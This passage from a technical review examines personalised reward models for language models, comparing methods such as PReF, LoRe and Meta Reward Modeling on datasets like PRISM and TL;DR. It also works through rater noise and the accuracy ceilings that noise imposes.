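LoRe finds a new rater's weights by minimising the loss on that person's comparisons. Like PAL, it requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues, allows negative weights, so it can represent a rater who dislikes what a base function rewards. It fits the weights by logistic regression with a ridge penalty, a problem with a single best solution.

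Learning the base functions is less stable, because the best functions and the best weights depend on each other. Training from different random starts can therefore produce different solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues start instead from a singular value decomposition of the table of recorded choices, a standard calculation that finds the few patterns accounting for most of the table's variation. They then refine the result by fitting the probabilities of the choices, with a penalty on large rater weights. Results varied more between training runs without the decomposition or the penalty.

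PReF also chooses which questions to ask. At each step it calculates the combination of base functions whose weight for the reader is most uncertain. If every pair so far matched in length, for example, this could be a combination that rewards length. A language model then generates two responses, one that scores high on that combination and one that scores low. With 15 questions chosen this way, the fitted model did as well as with more than 40 random ones.

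The method needs several people to judge the same pairs of responses, and few datasets have this overlap. In PRISM, each participant held their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate raters and generate 50 judgements per prompt. The base functions they learned from this expanded dataset therefore partly reflect simulated differences between people.

### Learning a good starting point

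PReF's penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and with every weight at zero all responses get the same score. Before the reader's first answer, the model therefore doesn't even predict a preference for correct spelling, which nearly everybody has. A better default would be the weights of a typical rater, or weights chosen so that a few answers are enough to adjust them to the reader.

Meta Reward Modeling, the method introduced in *One Adapts to Any*, learns such a starting point by practising on earlier raters as though they were new. One round of training goes as follows:

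1. Pick a few earlier raters (two at a time in the main experiments). Set aside 10 percent of each rater's training comparisons as a support set and use the other 90 percent as a query set.
2. In the inner loop, give each rater a copy of the shared starting weights and adjust the copy to fit the support set, usually with a single step.
3. Measure how well the adjusted weights predict the query set, which played no part in the adjustment.
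4. In the outer loop, change the starting weights and the base reward functions in the direction that would have made those predictions better.

After many rounds, a genuinely new rater needs only the adjustment in step 2, applied to their own comparisons.

Suppose the starting weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and a reader chooses a response that scores one point lower than the other on the first base function and one point higher on the second. The two responses tie under the starting weights, so the model gives the reader's choice a probability of 50 percent. A gradient step of size 1 changes the weights to 0 and 1. The outer loop then tests whether the new weights predict the reader's other choices, and if they don't, it changes the starting point or the base functions.

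On PRISM, the method takes a single, far smaller step, using an optimiser called Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam's first step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, so a new rater's weights stay within about 0.001 of the shared starting point. Training also adjusts the base functions, so their scores may be large enough for such small changes to matter. If they aren't, most of the method's accuracy comes from a good population model and very little from the individual's answers.

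Training on the average loss favours raters with common tastes, so the method gives extra weight to those it predicts badly. It sets a threshold at the median loss of the current batch and multiplies each rater's loss by a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with the loss. With the paper's settings, the multiplier is 0.73 for a rater whose loss is half a point above the threshold and 0.27 for one half a point below. Concentrating on the hardest tenth of raters to predict, instead of the hardest half, lowered overall accuracy and didn't help the raters who were hardest to predict. This is probably because a high loss can come from careless or inconsistent answers, which no starting point can predict, as well as from unusual tastes. Removing the extra weight altogether lowered accuracy for new raters by less than one percentage point, both overall and among the worst-predicted tenth.

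### Estimating the weights with their uncertainty

Another approach trains a network, called an encoder, to describe a rater from their past choices, with no fitting for each new person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced one such method, *variational preference learning* (VPL). VPL's encoder produces a probability distribution over lists of numbers describing the rater, and a second network calculates a score from such a list and the embedding of a response. The second network can represent more complicated tastes than a weighted sum can, but it also has to learn how to use the list. In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, VPL stopped improving after ten answers. Bose and colleagues also saw little improvement and found that the description of a rater hardly changed as more answers came in.

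Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine an encoder with base reward functions. The encoder turns each comparison into a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose centre estimates the rater's position in a space of tastes and whose variance is larger when the comparison gives less information. Multiplying the Gaussians gives one estimate for the rater, with each comparison weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance.

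In one dimension, suppose one comparison gives a mean of 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives a mean of 3 with a variance of 4. Their precisions are 1 and 0.25, which add up to 1.25. The product of the two distributions has a variance of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and a mean of (1 × 1 + 0.25 × 3)/1.25 = 1.4. The mean is below the plain average of 2 because the first comparison is more precise, and the variance is smaller than either of the original ones.

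Lee and colleagues intend the variance to be large for raters with few comparisons and for raters whose choices conflict. But the formula depends only on the number of comparisons and how informative each one is. If the second comparison had a mean of 30 instead of 3, the combined mean would rise to 6.8, but the variance would still be 0.8. The encoder also calculates each variance from a single comparison, so a conflict between two comparisons doesn't affect either variance. In their example of a rater with varied tastes and a wide distribution, the extra width must come from comparisons that were each less informative.

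Each base reward function also has a Gaussian in the same space, and the rater's weights are larger for bases whose centre and spread are closer to the rater's own. Continuing the example, suppose there are two bases with means of 1 and 3 and standard deviations of 1. The squared distances from the rater, counting differences in both mean and standard deviation, are 0.17 and 2.57. The formula raises e to the negative of each distance and scales the results to add up to one, which gives weights of about 0.92 and 0.08 (with the scaling constant set to 1). This takes 0.6 milliseconds for a new rater, compared with 83 to 114 for PAL, LoRe and PReF, which have to fit weights step by step. The time saved is too short for a reader to notice, but it would matter to a service that regularly updates the weights for millions of readers.

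Training also damps predictions, moving them toward 50 percent, when the base functions disagree. Suppose a rater gives equal weight to two base functions, and the chosen response in a pair leads by 3 on one and trails by 1 on the other. The average lead is 1, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula turns into a 73 percent probability. The two leads have a variance of 4, so the damped formula divides the average by √(1 + π × 4/8), or about 1.6, and gives 65 percent. If both functions had given a lead of 1, the variance would be zero and the probability would remain 73 percent. Pairs on which the base functions disagree also tend to influence training less.

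This second variance measures disagreement between the base functions and doesn't depend directly on how much evidence the system has about the rater. A rater whose thousand comparisons clearly show an even mix of two tastes gets the same damping as one whose weights are even for lack of evidence. The damping may still be useful, since accuracy fell on all three test datasets when Lee and colleagues removed it.

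### Putting past choices into a language model's input

*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model several of a person's earlier comparisons as text, followed by a new question. Training teaches the model to use these comparisons by repeatedly picking a rater, showing the model some of their choices, and testing it on another choice by the same person. This resembles the practice rounds of Meta Reward Modeling, except that the language model adapts as it reads and there are no rater weights to adjust. The method scores a response by the probability the model assigns to it, relative to an untrained copy, so the same model predicts the choices and writes the answers.

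The model can also first write a description of the person, guessed from their choices, and then answer the question using both the description and the choices. In one illustration, somebody prefers taking the children to a museum over a bar crawl. The model describes them as family-oriented and recommends a family-friendly stretch of coast when they ask for a trip to Mexico. Weights on length or humour could not produce that recommendation, because it depends on general knowledge about families and holidays. The same knowledge can mislead the model if the person chose the museum only because it was raining.

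Training this way requires choices from many people. Singh and colleagues generated more than a million by having language models play invented characters. When a character's description was too vague to imply a choice, they had a model add detail until it did. For example, after a question about careers in marketing, the model added a preference for hands-on experience to the description of a 22-year-old woman who enjoys local festivals. They found that the simulated choices had to be varied and consistent for the method to work on real people. Real raters have no such process to make their answers consistent, and they may never have decided how they feel about many of the questions.

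*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) relies more heavily on the written description. A language model reasons about why the person made each past choice, and tries to work out which differences between the two responses decided it. The model then condenses its reasoning into a persona and selects the most informative past choices to go with it. The persona and the selected choices form the prompt for scoring new responses. Because the guesses are in plain language, the reader could inspect and correct them. One disadvantage is that the method is slow, which led *One Adapts to Any* to test it on only a quarter of each person's comparisons.

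*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a persona and a scoring guide for each person, and adapts both to the situation. A reader might have one set of standards for an essay on ethics and another for a recipe. The criteria include philosophical engagement, sensitivity and breadth of ideas. At scoring time, the system combines several versions of the person's scoring scheme. It also groups raters into prototypes and draws on the preferences of similar people. This is meant to reduce the harm when the guide is wrong about someone's preferences.

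### Whether the model uses the choices it reads

A model can use a list of a person's past choices without learning which options the person preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this by swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in the list, so that it described a person with the opposite tastes. Only 14 percent of the predictions that had been correct changed. Yet the models weren't ignoring the list, since including it raised accuracy on one dataset's training data from 48 percent to 97 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned shortcuts, such as recognising a rater from their earlier questions, which would not help with new raters.

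Some predictions should hold after the swap, because people with opposite tastes in humour may still agree about spelling. But on two of the three datasets, a population model did no better than guessing, so shared preferences can't explain much of the result. The test used simulated raters and two small language models, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at tracking which response was chosen.

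Wang and colleagues' alternative is a form of test-time training, in which a system changes some of a network's internal weights while it is in use. For each past comparison, the network produces an internal list of numbers for the chosen response, k⁺, and another for the rejected one, k⁻. The method then updates a matrix W inside the network:

new W = W + η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here η sets the step size, and v is a direction derived from the part of the network that calculates the final score. In a simplified analysis with one layer, the score of a new response with internal list k rises by an amount proportional to the sum of (k⁺ − k⁻) · k over all past comparisons, where k⁺ and k⁻ are the lists for the chosen and rejected responses. A response therefore scores higher if it resembles the responses the person chose more than the ones they rejected. For a single comparison with k⁺ = (1, 0) and k⁻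 = (0, 1), a new response at (0.8, 0.3) gives a sum of 0.5, or −0.5 if the labels are swapped.

The system updates without repeated fitting and doesn't reread the person's history for every new response, so it ran 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a system that puts the person's choices in the input. When Wang and colleagues repeated the label swap, 78 percent of correct predictions changed. Even a perfect reversal of the personal part of the model wouldn't change all of them, because the shared part can outweigh it. If the shared part favours a response by 1 point and the personal part adds 0.5, the swap reduces that response's lead from 1.5 to 0.5, and the prediction stays the same.

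Wang and colleagues argue that a few rater weights are too restrictive for complex tastes, whereas their matrix can represent many more distinctions. But the comparison (k⁺ − k⁻) · k still depends on representations the network learned from other raters.

### When the new rater is unlike the others

All these methods assume that a new rater resembles some mixture of earlier ones. The assumption is explicit in the formulas of PAL and LoRe. In the methods that use a language model or test-time training, it comes from training, where the network learns what past choices usually imply about future ones. An unusual rater can violate the assumption in more than one way.

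Priya's weights are 1 and −1, which no weighted average of Carla's (1, 0) and Omar's (0, 1) can match. If Carla and Omar were the prototypes and could not be given negative weights, the best fit to Priya's two ratings would be an exact copy of Carla. The model would then predict +1 for essays A, C and D and fail to predict that D is her favourite. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of PAL and suggest learning new prototypes as new kinds of rater arrive. Allowing negative weights, as PReF does, solves the problem in this case.

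Negative weights don't help if the rater cares about something the base functions leave out. Suppose essay E has the same two numbers as D but addresses the reader as "you", which Priya can't stand. None of the earlier raters minded, so the factorisation has no number for it, and the model must predict the same rating for D and E whatever her weights are. If she gives E a −2, the extra rating makes the predictions worse. The least-squares fit to her three ratings changes her weights from (1, −1) to (−1/3, 1/3), which lowers the prediction for D from +2 to −0.67. The model also now predicts that she prefers B to A, the opposite of what she reported. A regression on the full embedding could eventually learn her objection, provided the embedding records how an essay addresses its reader, but it would need many more ratings.

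Adding base functions lets the model represent more tastes, but each one adds an unknown to estimate for every rater. The best number varied widely between papers. With 40 answers per person, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six. Lee and colleagues got their best results with eight or twelve, depending on the dataset, while *One Adapts to Any* reports that two were enough and that more made almost no difference. That last result may be weak evidence about human taste, since extra functions can't help much if each rater's weights barely move from the starting point.

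Base functions can also represent only the differences that earlier raters had a chance to express. Companies and researchers often give annotators detailed instructions on what counts as a good response, and Chen and colleagues point out that this makes the annotators' choices more alike. On a large set of image comparisons, their method beat the previous best model even with a single prototype, which amounts to a population model. A system trained on such data would have trouble predicting the ratings of anyone who disagrees with the instructions about what counts as good.

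It is hard to tell from the published tests how many people these methods work poorly for. In *One Adapts to Any*, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new raters on PRISM was about 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Chance alone could produce a figure that low when each person has only a few test comparisons. If everyone had nine comparisons and the model had a 65 percent chance of getting each one right, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37 percent.

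The "unseen" raters in these tests are also new only in that training left them out. Bose and colleagues, for instance, split PRISM's participants into two halves at random, so the new raters had the same mixture of tastes as the old ones. Lee and colleagues found their base functions about equally popular among seen and unseen raters and take this as a sign that the functions generalise, but two groups from the same pool would look alike anyway. A harder test would remove a whole group with a distinctive taste before learning the base functions, then try to predict that group's choices.

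## How well the models predict ratings they have not seen

To test for overfitting, researchers hold some ratings back, fit the model to the rest, and check its predictions against the ones they held back. In a split by item, the model learns from some of a rater's comparisons and predicts others by the same person. In a split by rater, researchers leave some people out of training altogether, then give the model a few comparisons from each of them and have it predict that person's other comparisons.

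A model can predict well for raters it was trained on and poorly for new ones. Lee and colleagues tested PReF on simulated raters. For raters it had trained on, who had each supplied 45 comparisons, it correctly predicted 94.4 percent of held-out comparisons, about four points more than a population model. For new raters, who had each supplied only nine, it predicted 81.1 percent, nine points less than the population model.

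PReF was 81.1 percent accurate, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The population model reached 90.5 percent without any information about the individual, because raters share many preferences. A model's high accuracy is therefore evidence that it has learned something about one person only if it beats a population model with the same features and training data.

Held-out tests became famous through the Netflix Prize. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,000 members and offered a million dollars for cutting its own system's prediction error by 10 percent. The contest measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars, known as root mean squared error. Netflix's system had an error of 0.9525 stars on the hidden test ratings, which set the target at 0.8572. The winning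 team reached 0.8567 in 2009 by blending hundreds of models. A simple population model, which predicts each film's average rating for everybody, had an error of about 1.05. The contest split the ratings by item only, and members had each supplied about 200 ratings on average, far more than most reward models get.

### Three test sets

Most tests of personal reward models use one or more of three datasets. In one of them, PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, according to Bose and colleagues. People scored several responses during these conversations, and researchers turn the scores into comparisons. After the usual filtering, each person has about six conversations.

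Reddit TL;DR contains choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. Only 40 raters made at least 50 choices, but they averaged nearly 4,000 each. To simulate a shortage of feedback, researchers usually train on only 100 or 150 choices from each known rater and 50 from each new one.

PersonalLLM uses simulated raters instead of people. Zollo and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them with ten existing reward models. Each simulated rater is a random weighting of those ten scores. In the most varied population, almost all of a rater's weight falls on a single reward model, so there are roughly ten types of rater. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their raters depict human behaviour faithfully. But simulated raters are cheap, and some papers, including the one by Wang and colleagues on test-time training, use only these.

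### Large gains on simulated raters, small ones on people

Lee and colleagues compared their personal model with a population model on all three datasets. The figures below are averages of the results for known and new raters.

| Dataset | Population model | Personal model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied raters | 90.4% | 95.3% | 4.9 |
| PersonalLLM, most similar raters | 94.7% | 96.6% | 1.9 |
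| TL;DR, 150 choices per known rater | 60.9% | 62.9% | 2.0 |
| PRISM | 60.1% | 61.8% | 1.7 |

For the most varied simulated raters, the personal model made about half as many errors as the population model. On PRISM, it made about 4 percent fewer errors, which amounts to about 190 more correct predictions out of roughly 11,000 comparisons.

The simulated raters suit this kind of model unusually well. They always give the same answer to the same question, and how much they like a response is a weighted sum of shared reward functions, as reward factorisation assumes. The population model also does well on them, although Zollo and colleagues found that simulated raters often disagree about which of the eight responses is best. It probably does well because each test comparison pairs a rater's favourite response with their least favourite, and raters with different favourites can still agree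 on which of those two is better.

*One Adapts to Any* found an even smaller gain on PRISM. With the same embeddings, Meta Reward Modeling scored 64.9 percent and the population model 64.4 percent, a gain of half a point that the paper does not mark as statistically significant. The paper's headline result for Meta Reward Modeling is 65.3 percent, which it does mark as a significant improvement, but that score used embeddings from a newer version of the underlying reward model. On TL;DR, the gain with the same embeddings was 1.0 to 1.2 points.

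Several other personal methods scored below the population model's 64.4 percent on PRISM: VPL scored 64.3 percent, GPO (a network that reads the embeddings of a person's past choices) 64.2, SynthesizeMe without fine-tuning 63.7, LoRe 63.0 and PAL 61.5. The deficits of VPL and GPO are well within the variation between random splits, but those of LoRe and PAL are larger. In Lee and colleagues' tests, VPL and LoRe again scored below the population model, LoRe by only 0.1 points. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis* (2025) also reports that a population model did better than every personal one on PRISM.

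In *One Adapts to Any*, training each rater's weights separately, without the learned starting point, lowered accuracy from 64.9 to 63.1 percent. The model still used the base reward functions, but it did worse than one that ignored individual differences. The likely cause is overfitting to each rater's few comparisons.

### The same method in three papers

LoRe's results differ greatly depending on who tested it:

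| Tested by | PRISM: population model | PRISM: LoRe | Most varied simulated raters: population model | Most varied simulated raters: LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 62.5% | 71.0% | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| *One Adapts to Any* | 64.4% | 63.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.1% | 60.0% | 90.4% | 89.0% |

Some of this variation comes from the test conditions. Lee and colleagues retrained a whole language model with 0.6 billion parameters, while the other two papers used fixed embeddings from a reward model with 8 billion. Lee and colleagues had about nine PRISM comparisons per person for training, while Bose and colleagues had fewer than four. The labels can differ too. Lee and colleagues kept only the highest- and lowest-scored response from each interaction, which removes many close calls. They also weight every comparison equally when averaging accuracy,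 while *One Adapts to Any* weights every rater equally. A score of 65 percent in one paper therefore does not necessarily mean a better model than 62 percent in another, and only gaps between models tested under the same conditions are informative.

These differences don't explain LoRe's 71.0 percent. *One Adapts to Any* used embeddings from the same family of reward models as Bose and colleagues, and like them kept people with at least six conversations and averaged over 20 random splits. Its population model came within two points of theirs, but its LoRe result was eight points lower. The cause could be different code or tuning. Each of the three papers found its own method best, and researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than a rival's. Two independent tests found no gain from LoRe on PRISM, so the original 8.5-point gain is weak evidence that personal models work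 that well on real people.

### What each extra comparison adds

Lee and colleagues tested the models with one to nine comparisons from each new PRISM rater. Accuracy generally rose with more comparisons, and their model was the most accurate throughout. Its lead over PAL, the next most accurate model, was largest with one comparison, at 1.9 points, and was 0.8 points with all of each person's comparisons. One choice between two responses gives very little information about a person, so the lead with one comparison probably comes from what the model learned from other raters.

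When the model had all of a new rater's comparisons, about nine or ten per person, it beat the population model by 1.4 points. Assuming the two models would have done equally well before the first comparison, each comparison added about 0.15 points on average.

The papers differ on which methods benefit from more answers. Bose and colleagues found that LoRe improved steadily while PAL and VPL hardly changed. In *One Adapts to Any*, every method tested improved steadily, and VPL was more accurate than LoRe when there were few answers.

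### The worst-predicted tenth

A model with good average accuracy may still predict some people's ratings badly, but sorting raters by accuracy exaggerates how badly. *One Adapts to Any* reports 38 percent accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM raters, which chance alone could explain.

With nine test comparisons per rater and a 65 percent chance of getting each one right, the model would still get three or fewer right for about 5 percent of raters, and four for another 12 percent. Sorting by results collects these unlucky cases at the bottom. The same calculation also comes close to the paper's figures for larger groups:

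| New PRISM raters | Reported accuracy | Expected if all raters were equally predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | 37.9% | 37.1% |
| Worst fifth | 43.9% | 42.3% |
| Worst half | 53.2% | 52.7% |

The match does not prove that the model predicts everyone's ratings equally well, because the calculation depends on the number of test comparisons per person, which averages nine in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM. With twenty per person, chance alone would put the bottom tenth at about 46 percent, and a result of 38 percent would point to real differences between raters. A better test would use half of each person's held-out comparisons to find the worst-predicted raters and the other half to measure the model's accuracy for them. For people who were just unlucky in the first half, accuracy would be about average in the second.

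### Whether the probabilities are right

A preference model gives a probability for each choice. The model is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. Calibration matters when a system has to decide whether it has enough information to act or should ask another question.

Lee and colleagues sorted predictions into ten bands by probability and measured the average gap between the predicted and actual frequencies. On PRISM, the gap was 8.4 percentage points for the population model and 2.7 for their personal model. On TL;DR with 100 choices per known rater, the gap was 13.5 points for the population model and 7.6 for the personal model. With 150 choices, the personal model's gap was slightly larger, at 12.2 points compared with 11.6.

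They also report the average Bradley-Terry loss, where lower is better. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.693. The population model picked the right response 60 percent of the time on PRISM but scored 0.686, barely better than this, because its confident mistakes cancelled most of the benefit. On TL;DR it scored 0.757 and 0.728 in the two settings, worse than always answering 50 percent. The personal model scored 0.635 on PRISM, a clear improvement, but 0.686 and 0.720 on TL;DR.

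The PRISM result does not show that knowing the rater improved calibration. Lee and colleagues' model moves its predictions toward 50 percent when its base functions disagree, which reduces overconfidence even if the rater weights are poor. Dividing a population model's scores by a constant chosen on held-out data can also reduce its overconfidence, but the comparison did not include a population model adjusted this way.

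### Predicting scores instead of choices

Personal information helps more when the task is to predict the score itself. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, took a population reward model and fitted two numbers for each of 1,394 PRISM participants:

predicted score = slope × model's reward + offset

The offset is higher for generous raters, and the slope is larger for raters who spread their scores widely. Like the MovieLens model, the method shrinks each rater's estimated offset and slope towards the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the error variance of the estimate. If the variance between raters' offsets is 100 and the error variance of one rater's estimate is 300, the weight is 0.25. A rater whose estimated offset is 20 points above average is then given an offset 5 points above average.

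On the 0–100 scale, using a personal slope and offset for each person instead of one slope and offset for everyone reduced the typical error from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6 percent. Personal offsets alone reduced it by 7.5 percent and personal slopes alone by 0.7 percent, so most of the gain came from learning how high each person tends to score. The method needed at least five ratings per person to beat the shared slope and offset, and with about three it did worse. A plain regression for each person needed twenty ratings to match them.

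Adding a personal offset and positive slope didn't change which response the reward model scored higher, because neither reorders one person's scores. Its accuracy on comparisons was 68.3 percent with or without them. For people left out of its training, the same model's accuracy was 64.0 percent. Most of the participants behind the higher figure had contributed to the training data, which probably explains much of the difference.

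Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English could replace the personal numbers. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant, and it explained 1.8 percent of the variation. A service therefore could not replace the first five ratings with a demographic profile.

### A test built around individual wishes

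In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build pairs of answers in which only the user's personal preferences would make one better than the other. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of about five things that the user wanted the answer to cover. The language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, one following the list and one deliberately avoiding it. For one question, the list included how to communicate with a supervisor. The answer that followed the list encouraged a structured conversation, while the other concentrated on technical matters.

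Human annotators rated the general quality of chosen answers at 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 on average, and rejected answers at 4.3 to 4.7. For how well the answers met the user's wishes, chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and rejected answers averaged 1.4 to 1.5.

Gemini-3-Flash scored highest, with 72.4 percent on arts questions, 75.9 on lifestyle and 75.5 on society. It may have had an advantage because it wrote the answers. All the models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the user's list, it scored 98 to 99 percent, so the pairs are easy to judge once the user's wishes are known.

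Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalisation, but in their main test the off-the-shelf models were given only the question and the two answers, with no information about the user. They were therefore working as population models, and the 76 percent measures how often a general judgement of which answer is better matches one person's wishes. Some of that accuracy may come from the rejected answers being of lower general quality. Style also helps a little. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" was right up to 65 percent of the time.

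A more direct test of personalisation added the user's past questions to the prompt, and most models did worse with them. When a separate model first turned this history into a guessed list of the user's wishes, accuracy returned to the level without any history and often exceeded it. For reward models trained for personalisation, adding a personal profile helped in 12 of 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter base model but often reduced accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter one.

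The benchmark tests whether a model can work out what someone wants from their earlier questions. It contains no past ratings, so it can't measure how well a model learns from ten scores. The correct answer also comes from the user's list, not from the user's choice between the two responses.

### Why the gains on real people are small

One explanation is that people differ little in what they want from these responses. In Lee and colleagues' tests with simulated raters, the gain fell from 4.9 points to 1.9 as the raters' tastes became more alike. Gains of about 1.9 points on PRISM and TL;DR would therefore be unsurprising if real raters mostly agreed.

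However, if people agreed and answered consistently, a good population model should predict nearly all their choices, but on PRISM and TL;DR it gets about a third or more wrong. Those errors must come from real disagreement, inconsistent answers, or shared preferences that the model fails to recognise. More capable features would help the model recognise shared preferences, but increasing Lee and colleagues' language model from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on PRISM by only 0.7 points.

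The other explanation is that people do differ, but a handful of noisy comparisons isn't enough to show how. The results from TL;DR give this some support. New raters there each supplied 50 choices, compared with about nine on PRISM, and the matched gain in *One Adapts to Any* was about twice as large. LoRe and GPO predicted worse than the population model on PRISM but better than it on TL;DR. However, the two datasets involve different tasks and TL;DR has only 40 raters, so the extra choices may not explain the better results. PRISM participants also chose their own conversations, so a person's few choices may cover unrelated subjects, and knowing which of two recipes they prefer is little help in predicting which political answer they would choose.

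TL;DR contains enough data to test whether a lack of data explains the small gains. Researchers could fit each rater's model to 50 choices, then 500, then 1,500, and see whether its lead over the population model grows. If the lead stayed near one point, a lack of data could not be the main reason. If it grew, most published tests would underestimate what a personal model can learn from a long-standing user. More choices would make the rater weights less uncertain, but they would not make an inconsistent rater's next answer predictable.

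## How consistently people rate the same thing twice

Suppose a reader gives an essay four stars on Monday and, having forgotten that score, gives it three on Thursday. A model that uses only the essay's features makes the same prediction on both days, so it must be wrong at least once. Its best prediction is 3.5, which is half a star off each time.

### The lowest reachable error for scores

Suppose each rating is the reader's average score for that essay plus random noise with variance σ². A perfect model would always predict the average, so its only error would be the noise, and its root mean squared error would be σ. Researchers call this lowest reachable error the magic barrier. If some ratings are noisier than others, the barrier is roughly the square root of the average variance, as Jasberg and Sizov show in *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017).

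We can't observe a reader's average rating for an essay, but it cancels when we subtract one of their ratings of the essay from another. This leaves the difference between two independent draws of noise, which has a variance of 2σ², so dividing the root mean square of the differences by √2 gives an estimate of σ. If a reader scores four essays 4, 3, 5 and 2, and later scores them 4, 4, 3 and 2, the differences are 0, 1, −2 and 0. Their root mean square is 1.12, so the estimate of σ is 0.79 stars.

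The estimate depends on how long the researchers wait between the two ratings. After a short gap, readers may remember their first score and repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. After a long gap, their taste may have changed, and the formula counts that change as noise.

In 2009, researchers who asked people to rate films repeatedly found that two ratings of the same film typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars, which corresponds to noise of 0.39 to 0.58 stars in a single rating. Jasberg and Sizov had 67 people rate five film trailers five times each, with other trailers in between. Depending on the trailer, 50 to 90 percent of people gave it at least two different ratings. They estimated the magic barrier, the lowest prediction error possible given this noise, at about 0.73 stars.

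That figure is probably a little high, because it covers only the 213 cases in which a person's ratings of a trailer varied and leaves out the 122 in which all five ratings were identical. Counting those 122 cases as noise-free lowers the barrier to 0.58. But the variance formula also makes the figure too low, because it divides by five instead of the four needed for an unbiased estimate. Correcting both problems gives about 0.65.

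Jasberg and Sizov applied their result to the Netflix Prize by giving each of the 2.8 million ratings in the test set a noise level drawn from the trailer experiment. The resulting barrier was 0.67 stars, compared with the winning team's error of 0.857. By this estimate, noise made up about 61 percent of the winner's squared error. The real share could be quite different, because Netflix members were rating whole films rather than trailers they had just watched several times.

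A companion paper, *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017), puts the probability that noisy ratings produced the winner's 10 percent lead over Netflix's own system at up to 30 percent. But that figure comes from simulations based on the 67 people's ratings, and noise almost averages out over millions of ratings. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* gives the barrier a standard deviation of only 0.0007 stars on the Netflix test set, compared with the winner's lead of 0.096 stars. Noise is a greater concern in tests with a few hundred ratings, where a worse model can easily come out ahead.

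Asking the same question many times would measure the noise more precisely, but people get tired. Jasberg and Sizov tested this with 110 people who rated photographs of European landmarks. Average ratings shifted after the first round, perhaps because people were still getting used to the photographs and the survey. Ratings were stable from the second round to the fourth, then became significantly more scattered in the fifth, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. The trailer experiment used all five rounds, so both effects may have inflated its estimate of the noise.

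They also calculate that locating a model's error reliably would take 500 to 2,000 repeats of each item. This assumes the worst case, in which the noise estimates for all items are too high or too low together. A system that needs only one noise level per reader can spread its questions over many items instead. If the noise follows a bell curve, having a reader rate 100 essays twice each gives an estimate of that level with a standard error of about 7 percent.

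Even a rater with carefully considered standards can rate the same thing differently months later. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), representatives of disability organisations rated from 1 to 5 how well generated images portrayed their communities. One of them rated some of the images again six months later, and the two sets of ratings had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it weights a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference.

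Most of the disagreements were by a single step. After looking at examples, the researchers concluded that the rater had become more or less sensitive to particular errors, not that the images were ambiguous. If we treat the kappa as a correlation between the two rounds, even a perfect model of this rater's average judgements would have a correlation of only √0.54, or about 0.73, with either round. This result comes from one person judging on behalf of a community, so it may not carry over to personal taste.

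### The accuracy ceiling for comparisons

Suppose a rater chooses essay A over essay B with probability p, and p is at least one half. The best prediction is always A, and it is right with probability p. If the rater answers twice, they choose A both times with probability p² and B both times with probability (1 − p)². Their self-agreement is the sum:

self-agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| Best possible accuracy (p) | Self-agreement |
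|---|---|
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |

A model can correctly predict a rater's answer more often than the rater repeats it, because the model always predicts the more likely answer, while the rater sometimes gives the less likely one the first time, the second time or both.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a figure for the formula. Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history. The assistant wrote one with access to stored information about the person and the other without it. Three days later, ten participants returned and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer for 51 of them (68 percent).

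If p, the chance that the rater makes their more usual choice on a pair, is the same for every pair, self-agreement of 68 percent means that p is 80 percent, so the accuracy ceiling is also 80 percent. But p may vary. Suppose the rater always makes the same choice on 36 percent of pairs and effectively tosses a coin on the other 64 percent. They will agree with themselves on all of the first group and half of the second, which is also 68 percent of pairs. Even the best model would be right no more often than that, so the ceiling in this case is 68 percent.

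These two cases are the extremes. For any single pair, the ceiling exceeds self-agreement by (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is never negative, so the overall ceiling can't be below 68 percent. Self-agreement rises at an increasing rate as p grows, so for a given average p, variation between pairs raises average self-agreement. For a given average self-agreement, the average p is therefore highest when all pairs have the same p, so the ceiling can't be above 80 percent.

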